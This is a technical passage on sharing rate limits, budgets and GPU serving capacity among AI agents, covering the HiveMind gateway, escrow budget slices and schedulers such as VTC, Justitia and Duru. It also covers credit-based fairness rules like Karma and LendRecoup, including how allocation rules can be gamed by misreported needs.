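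An operator can also move requests between servers instead of moving the limit. Stanojević and Shorten combined the two methods in *Load balancing vs. distributed rate limiting*. Their software sends each job to a server that is cheap to reach and shifts jobs away from servers where extra demand is expensive, while adjusting the local limits. They proved that the servers end up performing equally well if the limiters adjust the limits in small enough steps and the distribution of jobs across servers eventually settles.

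### Agents behind several gateways

Suppose an organisation's agents share a limit of 600 model calls a minute and reach the model provider through three gateways. In one minute they request 900 calls. Under random drop, each gateway refuses (900 − 600)/900 of the calls it receives, or one in three.

| Gateway | Calls requested | Full limit at each | Fixed limit of 200 each | Refuse one in three |
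|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 450 | 200 | 300 |
| B | 300 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| C | 150 | 150 | 150 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 900 | 550 | 600 |

Random refusal uses the whole pool, but an agent that sends twice as many calls gets twice as many through. When principals are rivals, this rewards those who ask for more than they need. A version of proportional share would avoid that by giving each gateway a limit proportional to its number of active root tasks. The gateways would have to exchange task identifiers as well as totals, or a task that used all three gateways would be counted three times.

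Refusing calls at random also makes long tasks likely to fail. If an agent needs ten calls and gives up at the first refusal, its chance of finishing is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7 percent. The agents would use the whole pool, but almost every task would fail.

Network traffic does not have this problem because it mostly uses TCP, a protocol that resends lost data. When data is lost, a TCP sender cuts its speed sharply and then raises it gradually. Discarding a little data therefore reduces demand, and all the tests by Raghavan and colleagues relied on this.

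Agents may instead retry at full speed. If they request 900 new calls every minute and repeat each refused call in the next minute, the gateways receive 1,200 calls in the second minute and 1,500 in the third. By the tenth minute they receive 3,600 and have to refuse 83 percent. Retries also make old estimates more harmful. If the gateways still refuse only one call in three during the second minute, they admit 800 calls instead of 600. If the surge is short and agents request only 300 new calls in the second minute, the 300 retries fit into the pool and the backlog clears.

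*HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo et al., 2026) describes eleven coding agents that shared one account without coordination. Three crashed after connection errors, wasting the roughly 135,000 tokens they had already used. According to the paper, the provider had enough capacity for all eleven, and starting them five seconds apart would have prevented the crashes.

HiveMind is a gateway that limits agents' calls to a provider, since the agents don't limit themselves. Its main rule, borrowed from TCP, is to halve the number of calls it allows at once when the provider returns an error or responds slowly, and to raise the number in small steps when responses are fast. It also retries failed calls for the agent, which only notices a longer wait. The waiting time roughly doubles with each attempt and includes a random part, so that calls that failed at the same time aren't all retried at the same time.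 With a base of one second, the gateway waits one to two seconds before the first retry, two to three before the second and four to five before the third. If the provider states a waiting time, HiveMind uses that instead.

In simulations with ten or more agents competing for calls, 72 to 100 percent of agents failed without HiveMind and 0 to 18 percent failed with it. Retrying mattered most, and when Agyemang and colleagues only limited how many calls could run at once, 81.8 percent of agents still failed. The size of the improvement depends on the harsh assumption that an agent without HiveMind stops at its first serious error. HiveMind is also a single gateway, so several copies would still need gossip or fixed shares to keep to a joint limit.

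### Prepaid slices of a budget

All the designs so far tolerate brief overshoot because the pool refills. If the sites carry 11 Mbps in one second, they can carry 9 in the next, and the average is still 10. A budget of $1,000 does not refill, so if the gateways spend $1,050 because their figures were out of date, they cannot recover the extra $50.

*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) measured this kind of error in a database with copies in three regions. Together, the clients subtracted more than the shared counter held, and the excess grew with the number of clients. Sub-agents that share an unlocked counter face the same race condition.

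The solution is escrow. O'Neil, in *The Escrow Transactional Method*, borrowed the word in 1986 from banking, where it refers to part of a balance that a bank sets aside for a particular purpose. O'Neil's method makes a reservation for each transaction, while Balegas and colleagues set an amount aside for each site. A site may spend its own slice without contacting anyone, and it can transfer part of the slice to another site. What it has left is

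slice received at the start + transfers received − transfers given − money spent

Only the site itself can record what it spends or gives away, so its figures for both are always current. Its records may be missing only transfers that have not yet reached it. Its estimate of its slice can therefore be too low but never too high, so the sites together cannot exceed the budget.

Suppose ten gateways divide $1,000 into slices of $100, and all the busy agents use gateways 1 and 2. Without transfers, these agents have to stop after spending $200, even though the other eight gateways still have $800. Balegas and colleagues avoid this by having a site request more when its slice falls below a threshold. It requests half the difference between its slice and a larger one at another site, which never gives up more than half of what it has. If gateway 1 has $20 left and gateway 3 has $100, gateway 1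 requests (100 − 20)/2 = $40, which leaves both with $60.

Transfers become more frequent as the money runs out. In a test with 6,000 units, most withdrawals were fast, but delays were more common towards the end, when sites repeatedly had to request more units from each other. Small remainders can also block large calls. If the ten gateways have $15 each, the group still has $150, but none of them can admit a call that needs a $20 reservation until another gateway sends it $5. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018), an overview of data structures that let copies of a database change independently, describes how a site without enough left can either refuse the withdrawal or contact a site that still has some to transfer.

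Smaller slices with a central reserve would leave less money unused at individual gateways, but the gateways would have to request more often. A single central counter avoids this problem and may be the better choice for many agent systems, because a round trip between regions in Balegas and colleagues' test took only 80 to 163 milliseconds, while HiveMind's default target for a response from the large model providers is two to three seconds. But if the counter becomes unreachable, every gateway that depends on it has to stop.

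### When the network splits

Escrow is most useful when gateways lose contact with each other. After gateway 3 has sent its $40, gateways 1 and 3 have $60 each and the other eight have $100 each, for a total of $920. Suppose a fault separates gateways 1 to 4 from gateways 5 to 10. The first group can spend $320 and the second $600. With the $80 already spent, total spending cannot exceed $1,000. Gateways can still transfer money within their own group, but if all the busy agents use gateways in the first group, they have to stop after spending $320, even though the second group still has $600.

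Without slices, each group would have its own copy of a counter showing $920 left. If both kept spending, the total could reach $1,920, and if all ten gateways lost contact with each other, it could reach $9,280. Raghavan and colleagues identify the same danger for traffic, where N disconnected limiters could admit N times the limit. They propose that each limiter lower its working limit by 1/N of the full limit for every other limiter it can no longer reach. A completely isolated limiter then enforces only its fixed share.

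The connection may fail during a transfer. If gateway 5 has just sent $50 to gateway 1, it has already deducted the money, but gateway 1 has not received it. Neither can spend the $50 until the connection returns, so the agents cannot exceed their budget but temporarily have $50 less to spend.

Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can avoid this loss of flexibility. Suppose the budget has $1 left that isn't assigned to any gateway, and the network splits. An agent on each side then requests $1. Neither side can detect whether the other has received a request. If each side must be able to approve requests on its own, both will approve, and the group will spend $2. To prevent this, the owner has to assign the dollar to one side in advance or let agents wait until the two sides can communicate again.

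A gateway that stops responding is harder to handle, because it may have crashed or only lost its connection. In Stanojević and Shorten's scheme, a designated neighbour takes over a failed site's share of the limit. If that site is still running, both use the same share. With a rate limit, the excess ends when the connection returns, but money overspent from a budget is lost. Balegas and colleagues note that the other sites can recover the share of a site that has failed permanently, because they have records of what it held. However, those records may not include its last purchases.

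Zhu and Wang require more than a timeout before a slice can be reused. Each slice has a version number, and the system first raises that number at every point where agents make payments or other external requests. These points then reject new requests that use the old number. Money for requests they had already accepted stays reserved, as it does after a lost reply, and only the rest of the slice becomes available to other gateways.

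## Duru: fair shares of a model server for agents that start other agents

A gateway can keep a group of agents within its call limit, but the calls it admits still compete for time and memory on the computers that run the model. This capacity constantly becomes available again, but some agents may wait far longer than others. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Duru, a scheduler that compares how long each task takes with how long it would take on an empty server. Duru treats a root task and all its sub-agents as one unit when sharing the server.

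### Why agents on one server delay each other

A model server has one or more workers, each a copy of the model running on at least one graphics processor (GPU). A worker reads the input of a call many tokens at a time, then writes the answer one token at a time. To use its GPUs well, the worker handles many calls together in a batch, and each writing step adds one token to every answer. When a call finishes, another takes its place in the batch.

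Calls that do not fit in the batch wait in a queue, usually in order of arrival, so a client that sends hundreds of calls at once delays everyone behind it. Calls in the same batch also slow each other down, because each step lasts until the worker has finished it for the whole batch. Lee and colleagues ran batches of 32 calls and increased the text behind each call from 3,840 to 122,880 tokens. Each step then took 2.7 to 3.8 times as long for two of the three models they tested. An agent with a short history can therefore get slower responses when its calls share a batch with those of agents with long histories.

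Memory is often the tightest limit. The worker stores intermediate results for every token in an agent's history to avoid recalculating them. *SAGA* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that these take up about 10.7 gigabytes for a history of 32,000 tokens on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. While the agent runs a tool, which can take from 50 milliseconds to more than 30 seconds, the worker can either keep these results, which ties up memory that other agents need, or discard them and rebuild them when the agent returns. On one server that discarded them, coding agents spent 38 percent of their time waiting for the worker to rebuild them.

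These delays add up because an agent makes many calls in sequence, so a server that treats every call equally can still slow some tasks much more than others. Suppose every call waits ten seconds. A person who asks for one answer that takes 40 seconds to write gets it after 50 seconds, or 1.25 times the normal time. An agent that makes 60 calls of two seconds each would take two minutes without the waits but takes twelve minutes with them, or six times as long.

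An agent can also starve. Suppose two agents, A and B, share a worker that has room for only one of their histories, and the worker keeps A's while A runs its tools. A then resumes immediately after every tool call, while B waits until A finishes its whole task. If other agents with stored histories keep returning, B may wait indefinitely.

### Equal tokens for each client

A limit on requests per minute treats a request of 200 tokens like one of 2,000, and it turns requests away even when the server has capacity to spare. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, counted tokens instead. Their scheduler, the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), keeps one counter per client:

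1. Each input token adds 1 to the counter and each output token adds 2, because output takes more work.
2. When the worker has room for another call, it takes the oldest call from the client with the lowest counter.
3. When a client returns after a break and its counter has fallen behind, VTC raises it to the lowest counter among the clients already waiting.

The third step prevents clients from saving unused service for later. Without it, a client that had been idle for an hour could monopolise the server until its counter caught up.

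VTC does not need to know an answer's length in advance because it updates the counter after every token. Sheng and colleagues proved that the gap in service between two clients that always have calls waiting stays below a fixed limit, however long they wait. In their main test setup, that limit was 40,000 weighted tokens.

They also replayed real requests to 27 models on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, treating each model as a client:

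| Rule | Tokens per second | Largest service gap |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 777 | 760 |
| At most 5 requests a minute each | 340 | 144 |
| At most 30 requests a minute each | 747 | 694 |
| VTC | 779 | 368 |

The strict request limit produced the smallest gap, but only by turning away so many requests that the server did less than half as much work. VTC halved the gap without reducing throughput.

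If each principal counts as one client, VTC also removes the gain from starting sub-agents, because all of them add to the same counter. Its weakness is that equal increases in the counter can represent very different amounts of service. For example, a call with 1,000 input and 100 output tokens adds 1,200 to the counter, and so does a call with 200 input and 500 output tokens. But the second call needs five times as many writing steps, and *Equinox* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that writing takes more than 90 percent of a call's time.

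Their scheduler, Equinox, therefore adjusts the charge for delay. A call adds

(input tokens + 4 × output tokens) / (1 + 0.1t)

to the client's score, where t is the time the call has waited plus its predicted running time. The call with 500 output tokens adds 1,100 if t is 10, but only 440 if t is 40, so clients that have waited longer move up the queue. A second score tracks how heavily each client's calls use the GPU. Equinox gives the first score a weight of 70 percent and the second 30 percent, and serves the client with the lowest total.

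In a test with two very different clients, Equinox reduced the average service gap from 1,106 under VTC to 151. With a simpler predictor of answer length the gap was 1,005, so most of the gain depended on good predictions. Wei and colleagues also report 13 percent better fairness across three serving systems, but they measured this with Equinox's own score, which the other schedulers do not try to equalise.

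### Finishing whole agents in a fair order

Equinox still counts each client's usage call by call, but people waiting for an agent mostly care when its whole task is done. Suppose two agents each need the entire server for 10 minutes. If they share it equally, both finish after 20 minutes. If they run one after the other, the first finishes after 10 minutes and the second still finishes after 20.

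Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Justitia*, built a scheduler on this idea. Justitia works out the order in which agents would finish if they shared the server equally, then gives them priority in that order. It measures the cost of a call by how much memory the call occupies and for how long. With p input tokens and d output tokens, the cost is

pd + d²/2

By this measure, the two calls that VTC treats as equal have costs of 105,000 and 225,000. An agent's total cost, C, is the sum of the costs of all its calls, including those that run in parallel.

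Justitia determines the finishing order with a virtual clock that advances at a rate of M/N, where M is the server's memory and N is the number of agents that would be active under equal sharing. An agent with cost C that arrives when the clock shows V gets the finishing mark V + C, and the agent with the lowest mark goes first. Suppose a large agent with a cost of 2,000 arrives when the clock shows 1,000, so its mark is 3,000. A small agent with a cost of 600 that arrives at 2,000 gets the mark 2,600 and goes ahead of it. If the small agent arrives at 2,500 instead, its mark is 3,100 and it has to wait. New arrivals therefore cannot delay the large agent forever, as they could if the server always took the shortest job first.

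In a test with 300 agents, Justitia cut the average completion time by 57.5 percent compared with VTC. It finished 92 percent of agents no later than VTC did and delayed the rest by at most 26 percent.

When an agent arrives, Justitia has to predict the total resources it will use, based on 100 earlier runs of the same kind of agent. These predictions were off by 53 percent on average. Even random errors of up to a factor of three, though, lengthened the average completion time by only 9.5 percent. But the agents tested with Justitia followed set routines, such as summarising a document in parts. Coding agents that choose their own steps, like those that Bai and colleagues tested, are harder to predict.

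SAGA, the scheduler by Guo and colleagues, also treats the whole task as the unit but gives priority by deadline. A customer's claim on the server is the sum, over all its tasks, of

remaining work / time left until the deadline

A task with 60 seconds of work left and 120 seconds until its deadline adds 0.5 to the claim. If the deadline is only 30 seconds away, the same work adds 2 and gets four times as much capacity. Splitting the task into parts does not raise the claim, because the parts contain the same total work. If customers can choose their own deadlines, they can raise the claim by setting tighter ones.

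Guo and colleagues tested SAGA with ten customers, three of whom used the server only lightly. These light users met 98.7 percent of their deadlines, compared with 43.2 percent on a server that took calls in order of arrival. But SAGA's throughput was about 30 percent lower than that of a schedule designed to complete as many tasks as possible. SAGA also relies on predictions of how much work remains.

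### How Duru measures slowdown

Duru's measure needs no forecast, because it uses only the waiting and the work that have already happened. An agent's slowdown is

S = (R + Q) / A

where R is the time its calls spend running on the shared server, Q is the time they spend waiting, and A is the time they would take on an empty server. Time spent in tools does not count. If an agent's calls would take 10 minutes alone but run for 15 minutes and wait for another 15, the slowdown is 3.

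For a task with sub-agents, Duru adds up the times of the root agent and all its sub-agents before dividing:

S = sum of (R + Q) / sum of A

Suppose the root agent needs 20 seconds when running alone but takes 60, while its sub-agent needs 80 but takes 120. The task's slowdown is 180/100 = 1.8. This is closer to the sub-agent's slowdown of 1.5 than to the root agent's 3, because the sub-agent accounts for 80 of the 100 seconds needed.

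Adding up the sub-agents' times can hide one that is very slow. Suppose eight sub-agents run in parallel and each would need 10 minutes alone. If seven take 10 minutes and the last takes 50, the slowdown in total time is only 120/80 = 1.5. But if the task needs all eight results, it finishes after 50 minutes instead of 10.

Nobody can observe A while the server is busy, so Lee and colleagues timed single steps on an otherwise empty server for many input and history sizes. Duru estimates A by adding up the matching times as the agent completes its steps. In tests on three sets of recorded agent sessions, these estimates were off by less than 2 percent on average and by 4.2 percent at most.

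A high slowdown can mean that the scheduler is unfair or just that the server is busy. To separate the two, Duru compares each agent with an ideal server that divides its workers equally among root tasks. An agent's due share of a worker is

ρ = min(1, (G/N) / k)

where G is the number of workers, N is the number of root tasks with a call waiting or running, and k is the number of agents in this task with such a call. G/N is the share of the whole task. Dividing it by k splits it equally among the task's agents, and the 1 reflects the assumption that no agent can use more than one worker.

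The normalised slowdown, U, is the sum of ρ over all the time the agent has a call waiting or running, divided by A. If ρ stays constant, U = ρS. For a task with sub-agents, U is the average over its agents, weighted by the work each has done. A value of 1 means the task got its fair share, and a higher value means it got less. For example, if four single-agent tasks share two workers, each is due half a worker. A task with a slowdown of 2 has received its fair share (U = 1), while one with a slowdown of 3 has received less (U = 1.5).

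### Why the unit matters

Suppose two workers serve two tasks. One task has a single agent, and the other has a root agent waiting for results from eight sub-agents, all of which have calls waiting or running. Splitting the workers equally among the nine active agents gives each agent 2/9 of a worker, while splitting them equally between the two tasks gives each task one worker.

| | Equal shares per agent | Equal shares per root task |
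|---|---|---|
| Task with one agent | 0.22 workers | 1 worker |
| Task with eight sub-agents | 1.78 workers | 1 worker |
| Each of the eight sub-agents | 0.22 workers | 0.125 workers |

When each agent gets an equal share, a task gains by starting sub-agents. Sixteen sub-agents would cut the first task's share to 2/17 of a worker, or about 0.12.

The unit also determines whether anyone notices the problem. If the single agent has 10 minutes of work and gets 2/9 of a worker throughout, it needs 45 minutes. Its normalised slowdown is 2/9 × 45/10 = 1 when measured against an equal share per agent, so the server seems fair, but 4.5 when measured against an equal share per root task.

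Duru's rule still allows a task to benefit from working in parallel. With four workers and the same two tasks, each task is due up to two workers, but the task with a single agent can use only one. The other task reaches its full share of two workers with two sub-agents, and adding more does not raise that share. The formula leaves the fourth worker unassigned, whereas max-min fairness would give it to the task that can use it. In practice Duru does not leave that worker idle, and a task that uses it scores below 1.

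### Efficiency measures that starve agents

Several techniques that raise a server's output also make some agents wait much longer. The clearest example is keeping histories in memory during tool calls. Lee and colleagues tested this with 100 recorded sessions of GitHub's coding agent, running 18 at a time. The technique lowered the median normalised slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0, but raised the 99th percentile, the level that only 1 percent of agents exceed, from 6.6 to 10.7. Most agents gained because their histories were ready when their tool calls finished, but a few had to wait for memory.

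The trade-off worsens under load. On another set of sessions, Continuum, a scheduler that keeps histories for a limited time, reached up to 3.5 times the throughput of first come, first served. But its 99th percentile rose from 3.5 to 25.5 as the number of agents grew.

Limiting how many agents a server admits can keep its memory from overflowing, but the agents then wait to be admitted instead. With ThunderAgent, a method that admits agents only while their histories fit in memory, the most delayed agents at high load spent most of their time waiting for admission. Short tasks were slowed by the largest factor, because the same wait is longer relative to their normal running time.

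Sending agents back to the worker that holds their history avoids rebuilding it but can overload some workers while others have room. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, this imbalance grew with the number of GPUs, even when the number of agents per GPU stayed the same.

Using separate GPUs for reading and writing stops long inputs from interrupting other agents' answers, but it reduces slowdown only if the split suits the workload. Assigning five of eight GPUs to reading and three to writing cut the 99th percentile of slowdown from 4.9 to 2.9, while an even split raised it to 5.9 because inputs queued for the reading GPUs.

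### Duru's exceptions and their cost

Duru puts the waiting agents with the highest normalised slowdown first, both at the router that assigns agents to workers and in each worker's own queue. If an agent's history does not fit in memory, Duru temporarily skips it and lets an agent with a smaller history use the space. Skipping keeps the GPUs busy, but on its own it could leave agents with large histories waiting forever.

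The router therefore admits a waiting agent once its score reaches 1, even if the memory budget is full. It then pauses agents that are busy with tools, starting with those that need the least memory, until the total is back within the budget.

An exception can push other agents' histories out of GPU memory, and the worker must reload or rebuild them later. If the threshold is too low, this extra work can outweigh the time saved and make both throughput and fairness worse. If Duru never makes exceptions, it reuses more stored histories, but the worst-off tasks wait much longer. A threshold of 1 worked well on all the workloads Lee and colleagues tried.

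They compared Duru with ThunderAgent in 15 combinations of model, workload and GPU type. The agents needed about 1.3 times the available GPU memory, so they had to compete for it. Duru lowered the 99th percentile of normalised slowdown by a geometric mean of 44.4 percent. Its throughput ranged from 8.2 percent lower than ThunderAgent's to 27.4 percent higher.

Fairness improved in 14 of the 15 combinations, by between 13.8 and 79.5 percent. It got worse in the other one, Qwen3-Coder with the GitHub sessions on Nvidia's H100 GPUs. These sessions contain many long inputs, and processing them slowed the answers in progress. Reordering the queue cannot remove that interference.

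Duru can also add GPUs when the worst-off tasks approach five times their normal running time. In a simulated replay of 48 hours of GitHub traffic, it kept 97.4 percent of tasks within that limit using 76 GPUs on average. Nvidia's Dynamo system kept 93.4 percent within it using 89. Both systems used the same rule for adding GPUs, so the difference came from Duru scheduling the delayed tasks first.

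### One principal with many root tasks

Duru counts root tasks regardless of who owns them. The principal with eight sub-agents can therefore regain the whole advantage by opening eight root tasks instead. N rises from 2 to 9, each task gets 2/9 of a worker, and the other principal's share drops from 1 worker to 0.22 again.

New tasks may also move up the queue quickly. A task with no completed work has no A to divide by, so Duru uses the estimated time of its next five steps. If that estimate is two seconds and the task's fair share is a quarter of a worker, its score reaches 1 after eight seconds of waiting. A task with 100 seconds of completed work gains only 0.02 in the same time. This helps short tasks that really are new, but it also rewards anyone who splits a long task into many short ones.

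*Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) calls this kind of gain "Sybil amplification", after the term for posing as many users at once. It can arise whenever the allocation rule ignores who owns the agents. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) shows that, in one type of market, a division can be fair to every identity but unfair to the principals behind them.

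A scheduler could close this gap by dividing the workers among principals first, then among each principal's root tasks, then among the agents in each task. With two principals and two workers, the eight root tasks would share one worker and the single task would keep the other. VTC already keeps a counter for each client, so a provider could share the server among clients, as VTC does, and use Duru's measure of slowdown.

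The provider would still have to recognise a principal who opens eight accounts. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* suggests making identities costly to create. The provider could also set shares in proportion to what each account pays, which VTC's weights allow. A principal who pays $80 would then get the same total share from one account as from eight accounts at $10 each. This doesn't work for free accounts, so the provider would have to verify who owns them or limit them as a group.

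## Karma and LendRecoup: credits for agents that give up their share

VTC gives clients no credit for time they leave a server idle. This can seem unfair to a principal who helped pay for the hardware. If three companies pool their servers and one lets the others use its machines for weeks, it may reasonably expect priority when it has a big job of its own. In *Credit Fairness*, Zahedi and Freeman (2026) define this kind of priority and prove that guaranteeing it involves a trade-off.

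### What a sharing rule should achieve

Suppose agents A, B and C work for three companies that each put one GPU into a pool. The pool refills, since every GPU is free again each hour, but an hour in which a GPU stands idle is lost. What agent i contributes is its endowment, eᵢ, and all the endowments add up to E. In round t, agent i needs dᵢₜ units, reports a need of d′ᵢₜ, which may be false, and receives aᵢₜ. Each unit up to its true need is worth 1 to it and any further unit is worth nothing, so its total benefit is

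Uᵢ = sum over all rounds of min(aᵢₜ, dᵢₜ)

Three properties matter most:

- **Pareto efficiency:** Nobody can get more without someone else getting less. In this model, if any agent gets less than it reported needing (aᵢₜ < d′ᵢₜ), the whole pool must be in use: the sum of min(aⱼₜ, d′ⱼₜ) over all agents j equals E.
- **Sharing incentives:** An honest agent never does worse than it would alone with its endowment. After every round, Uᵢ must be at least the sum of min(eᵢ, dᵢₜ) so far.
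- **Strategyproofness:** No agent gains by lying. Whatever the others report, Uᵢ with honest reports must be at least as high as Uᵢ with any other reports.

If the companies keep their GPUs separate, they have nothing to lie about and nobody loses by taking part, but GPUs stand idle while other agents need them. *Dynamic Proportional Sharing* (Freeman, Zahedi and colleagues, 2018) proves that max-min fairness, applied separately in each round, has all three properties. It can still produce very uneven totals. In the paper's example, A and B need two GPUs in each of three rounds, while C needs none until the third round and then needs six.

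| Agent | Needs | Alone | Max-min in each round | With credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 4 | 1.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 3 |
| B | 2, 2, 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 4 | 1.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 3 |
| C | 0, 0, 6 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 |

In the first two rounds, any efficient rule gives C's GPU to A and B, because only they can use it. In the third round, max-min fairness ignores C's earlier lending and gives each agent one GPU. Pooling the GPUs has added two units of useful work, and A and B get both. A rule with credits records that C lent one unit in each of the first two rounds and lets it recover them in the third, so all three agents end with 3 units. C gets the whole gain, while A and B get no more than they would have had alone, though they get some of it earlier.

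The gap can be much larger than in this example. *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) shows that when n users have the same average need, max-min fairness in each round can give one user a total on the order of n times another's. Needs vary a lot in practice. In records from Google and Snowflake, the standard deviation of a user's need was at least half the mean for 40 to 70 percent of users.

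### Equalising the running totals

The simplest remedy is to apply max-min fairness to the total each agent has received since the start. In the example, A and B have each received 3 units after two rounds and C has received none, so C gets all three GPUs in the third round.

This rule can penalize an agent that has never borrowed anything, because it ranks agents by how much they have used, whether the units were their own or someone else's. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, three agents contribute 3 units each per round. For nine rounds, A needs 1 unit, B needs 2 and C needs 6. All of them get what they need, and B lends one unit each round. In the tenth round, A and B need 9 each and C needs 6. A has the lowest running total, at 9 units compared with 18 for B and 54 for C, so A gets all 9 units. B gets nothing and ends with 18 units, although it would have had 21 alone.

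### Karma

Vuppalapati and colleagues' rule, Karma, protects part of each agent's share and uses credits to allocate the rest. Each agent has a fair share of f units, and the operator chooses a fraction α between 0 and 1. In every round:

1. Each agent gets what it asks for, up to a guaranteed αf units.
2. Each agent receives (1 − α)f credits as compensation for the part of its share that goes into the common pool.
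3. An agent that needs less than αf donates the rest and earns one credit for every donated unit that another agent borrows. If there are more donations than borrowers need, units from the donor with the fewest credits go first.
4. An agent that needs more than αf can borrow at a price of one credit per unit. Each unit goes to the borrower who has the most credits at that moment.

Vuppalapati and colleagues give an example in which f = 2, α = ½ and each agent starts with 6 credits. Agents A, B and C each need 10 units in total over five rounds.

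| Round | Units for A, B, C | Credits afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 4, 8, 9 |
| 3 | 0, 3, 0 | 6, 7, 11 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 4 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |

In the fourth round, the agents need more than the six units available. Each agent gets its guaranteed unit, and C gets the other three because it has the most credits. Each agent finishes with 8 units in total, whereas max-min fairness in each round would have given them 10, 9 and 5.

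A higher α gives agents more security in each round but less equality over time. With α = 0, Karma is the same as equalising the running totals, which are 3, 3 and 3 in Zahedi and Freeman's example. With α = ½ the totals are 3.5, 3.5 and 2, and with α = 1 they return to 4, 4 and 1, because the full guarantee leaves nothing to repay C with.

A partial guarantee also does not restore sharing incentives. In the ten-round example, α = ½ would guarantee B 1.5 units in the last round, but A would get everything beyond the guarantees because it has more credits. B would end with 19.5 units, fewer than the 21 it would have had alone.

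### LendRecoup

Zahedi and Freeman treat a credit as a claim to one unit that an agent has lent. They call a rule credit fair if it is possible to keep a balance c for every agent, starting at zero, that meets five conditions:

1. An agent that uses less than its endowment loses no credits and gains at most one for each unit it leaves. An agent that uses more gains none and loses at most one for each extra unit.
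2. If the other agents together use more than they contributed, the agent whose units they are using gains at least that many credits.
3. The total number of credits never rises.
4. An agent that is not in debt can always have its full endowment. An agent in debt can have its endowment minus what it owes.
5. No agent gets more than its endowment plus its balance while another agent that needs more gets less than its own endowment plus balance.

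A rule that is both credit fair and efficient also satisfies sharing incentives. In any round, only an agent in debt can get less than it would have had alone, and it never has to give back more than it owes.

LendRecoup meets all five conditions. When the pool covers all needs, every agent gets what it asked for. The software assigns any surplus on paper to agents with low needs, so that nobody earns credits for units that no one wanted. When there is a shortage, it works as follows:

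1. It calculates each agent's claim, which is e + c, or zero if that is negative.
2. It ignores any part of a request that exceeds the agent's claim. If the remaining requests use up the pool, it divides the pool among them by max-min fairness, in proportion to endowments.
3. If units are left over, it gives them to agents that still need more, starting with those that have received the least relative to their endowments.
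4. It adds e − a to each agent's balance.

In the ten-round example, the balances after nine rounds are 18 for A, 9 for B and −27 for C. C therefore can't claim anything, while A and B can each claim all 9 units they need. They get 4.5 each, and B ends with 22.5 units, more than it would have had alone.

Karma's balances would differ by the same amounts here, but the two rules use the balances differently. Karma gives every contested unit beyond the guarantee to the agent with the most credits, even if others are also owed something. LendRecoup treats A and B alike because both are owed more than they need.

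| Rule | Efficient | Sharing incentives | Strategyproof | Credit fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their endowment | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Max-min in each round | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Max-min on running totals | Yes | No | No | No |
| Karma, partial guarantee | Yes | No | No | No |
| Karma, full guarantee (α = 1) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| LendRecoup | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

### How an agent can profit from a lie

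When a rule takes past allocations into account, an agent may gain by appearing poorer than it needs to be. Fikioris and colleagues illustrate this with a pool of 8 units per round and a rule that equalises running totals. Agent A needs 8 units in all three rounds, B needs 8 in the first and third, and C needs 8 in the second.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is honest | A 4, B 4 | A 2, C 6 | A 3, B 5 | 9 |
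| A reports no need in round 1 | B 8 | A 4, C 4 | A 6, B 2 | 10 |

A gives up 4 units in the first round, so it enters the second with the same total as C and gets 2 more units than it would have otherwise. In the third round, B is far ahead because of the units A gave up, so A recovers most of them. A and B each end up one unit better off, and C gets less as a result.

Fikioris and colleagues prove that under this rule an agent never gains by exaggerating its needs, and can raise its total by at most half by understating them. The proof shows that if an agent would have received R units by being honest, the agents that benefit from its lie gain at most R in total. It also shows that whenever the liar gains, some other agent gains at least as much, so the liar gains at most R/2. In the worst known case, the gain approaches 41 percent as the number of agents grows. The same bounds hold if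 every agent is guaranteed a fraction of its fair share.

The lie is also risky. If B had not come back in the third round, A would have received 14 units by being honest and only 12 by lying. Vuppalapati and colleagues show that, with n agents, an agent that misjudges others' future needs can reduce its total by a factor of (n + 2)/2, or threefold with four agents and sixfold with ten. Agents that coordinate their reports are a greater concern because they know more about each other's plans, but a group cannot gain by exaggerating its needs and can at most double its useful total by understating them. For Karma, Vuppalapati and colleagues prove these results only when α = 0.

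LendRecoup offers a weaker protection called online strategyproofness. An agent that has been honest so far cannot get more in the current round by lying in it. The example is consistent with this guarantee, since the agent gets 4 fewer units at first by lying and benefits only later.

### Why no rule has every property

LendRecoup's weakness is unavoidable. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no anonymous rule can be strategyproof, credit fair and efficient. A rule is anonymous if the agents' names make no difference, so two agents who swap reports also swap what they receive.

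The proof uses three agents with endowments of 1 and the following needs over five rounds:

| Agent | Needs | Gets if A is honest | Gets if A reports 0 in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 0, 0, 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 1.5, 0, 0, 3 |
| B | 3, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 2, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| C | 0, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 0, 1.5, 2, 2, 0 |

If A is honest, it uses its own unit in the first round and B borrows C's. This gives C a credit, so C gets 2 units in the second round, which clears B's debt. A lends its unit to C in each of the next two rounds. By the fifth round, A can claim 3 units, but B is free of debt and can claim its own unit, so A gets 2, for a total of 4.

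If A says it needs nothing in the first round, B borrows from both A and C. A and C are now in the same position, so an anonymous rule has to give them 1.5 units each in the second round. B has borrowed 2 units and repaid only 1, so in the fifth round it still owes 1 and can claim nothing. A gets all 3 units in that round, which raises its total to 4.5.

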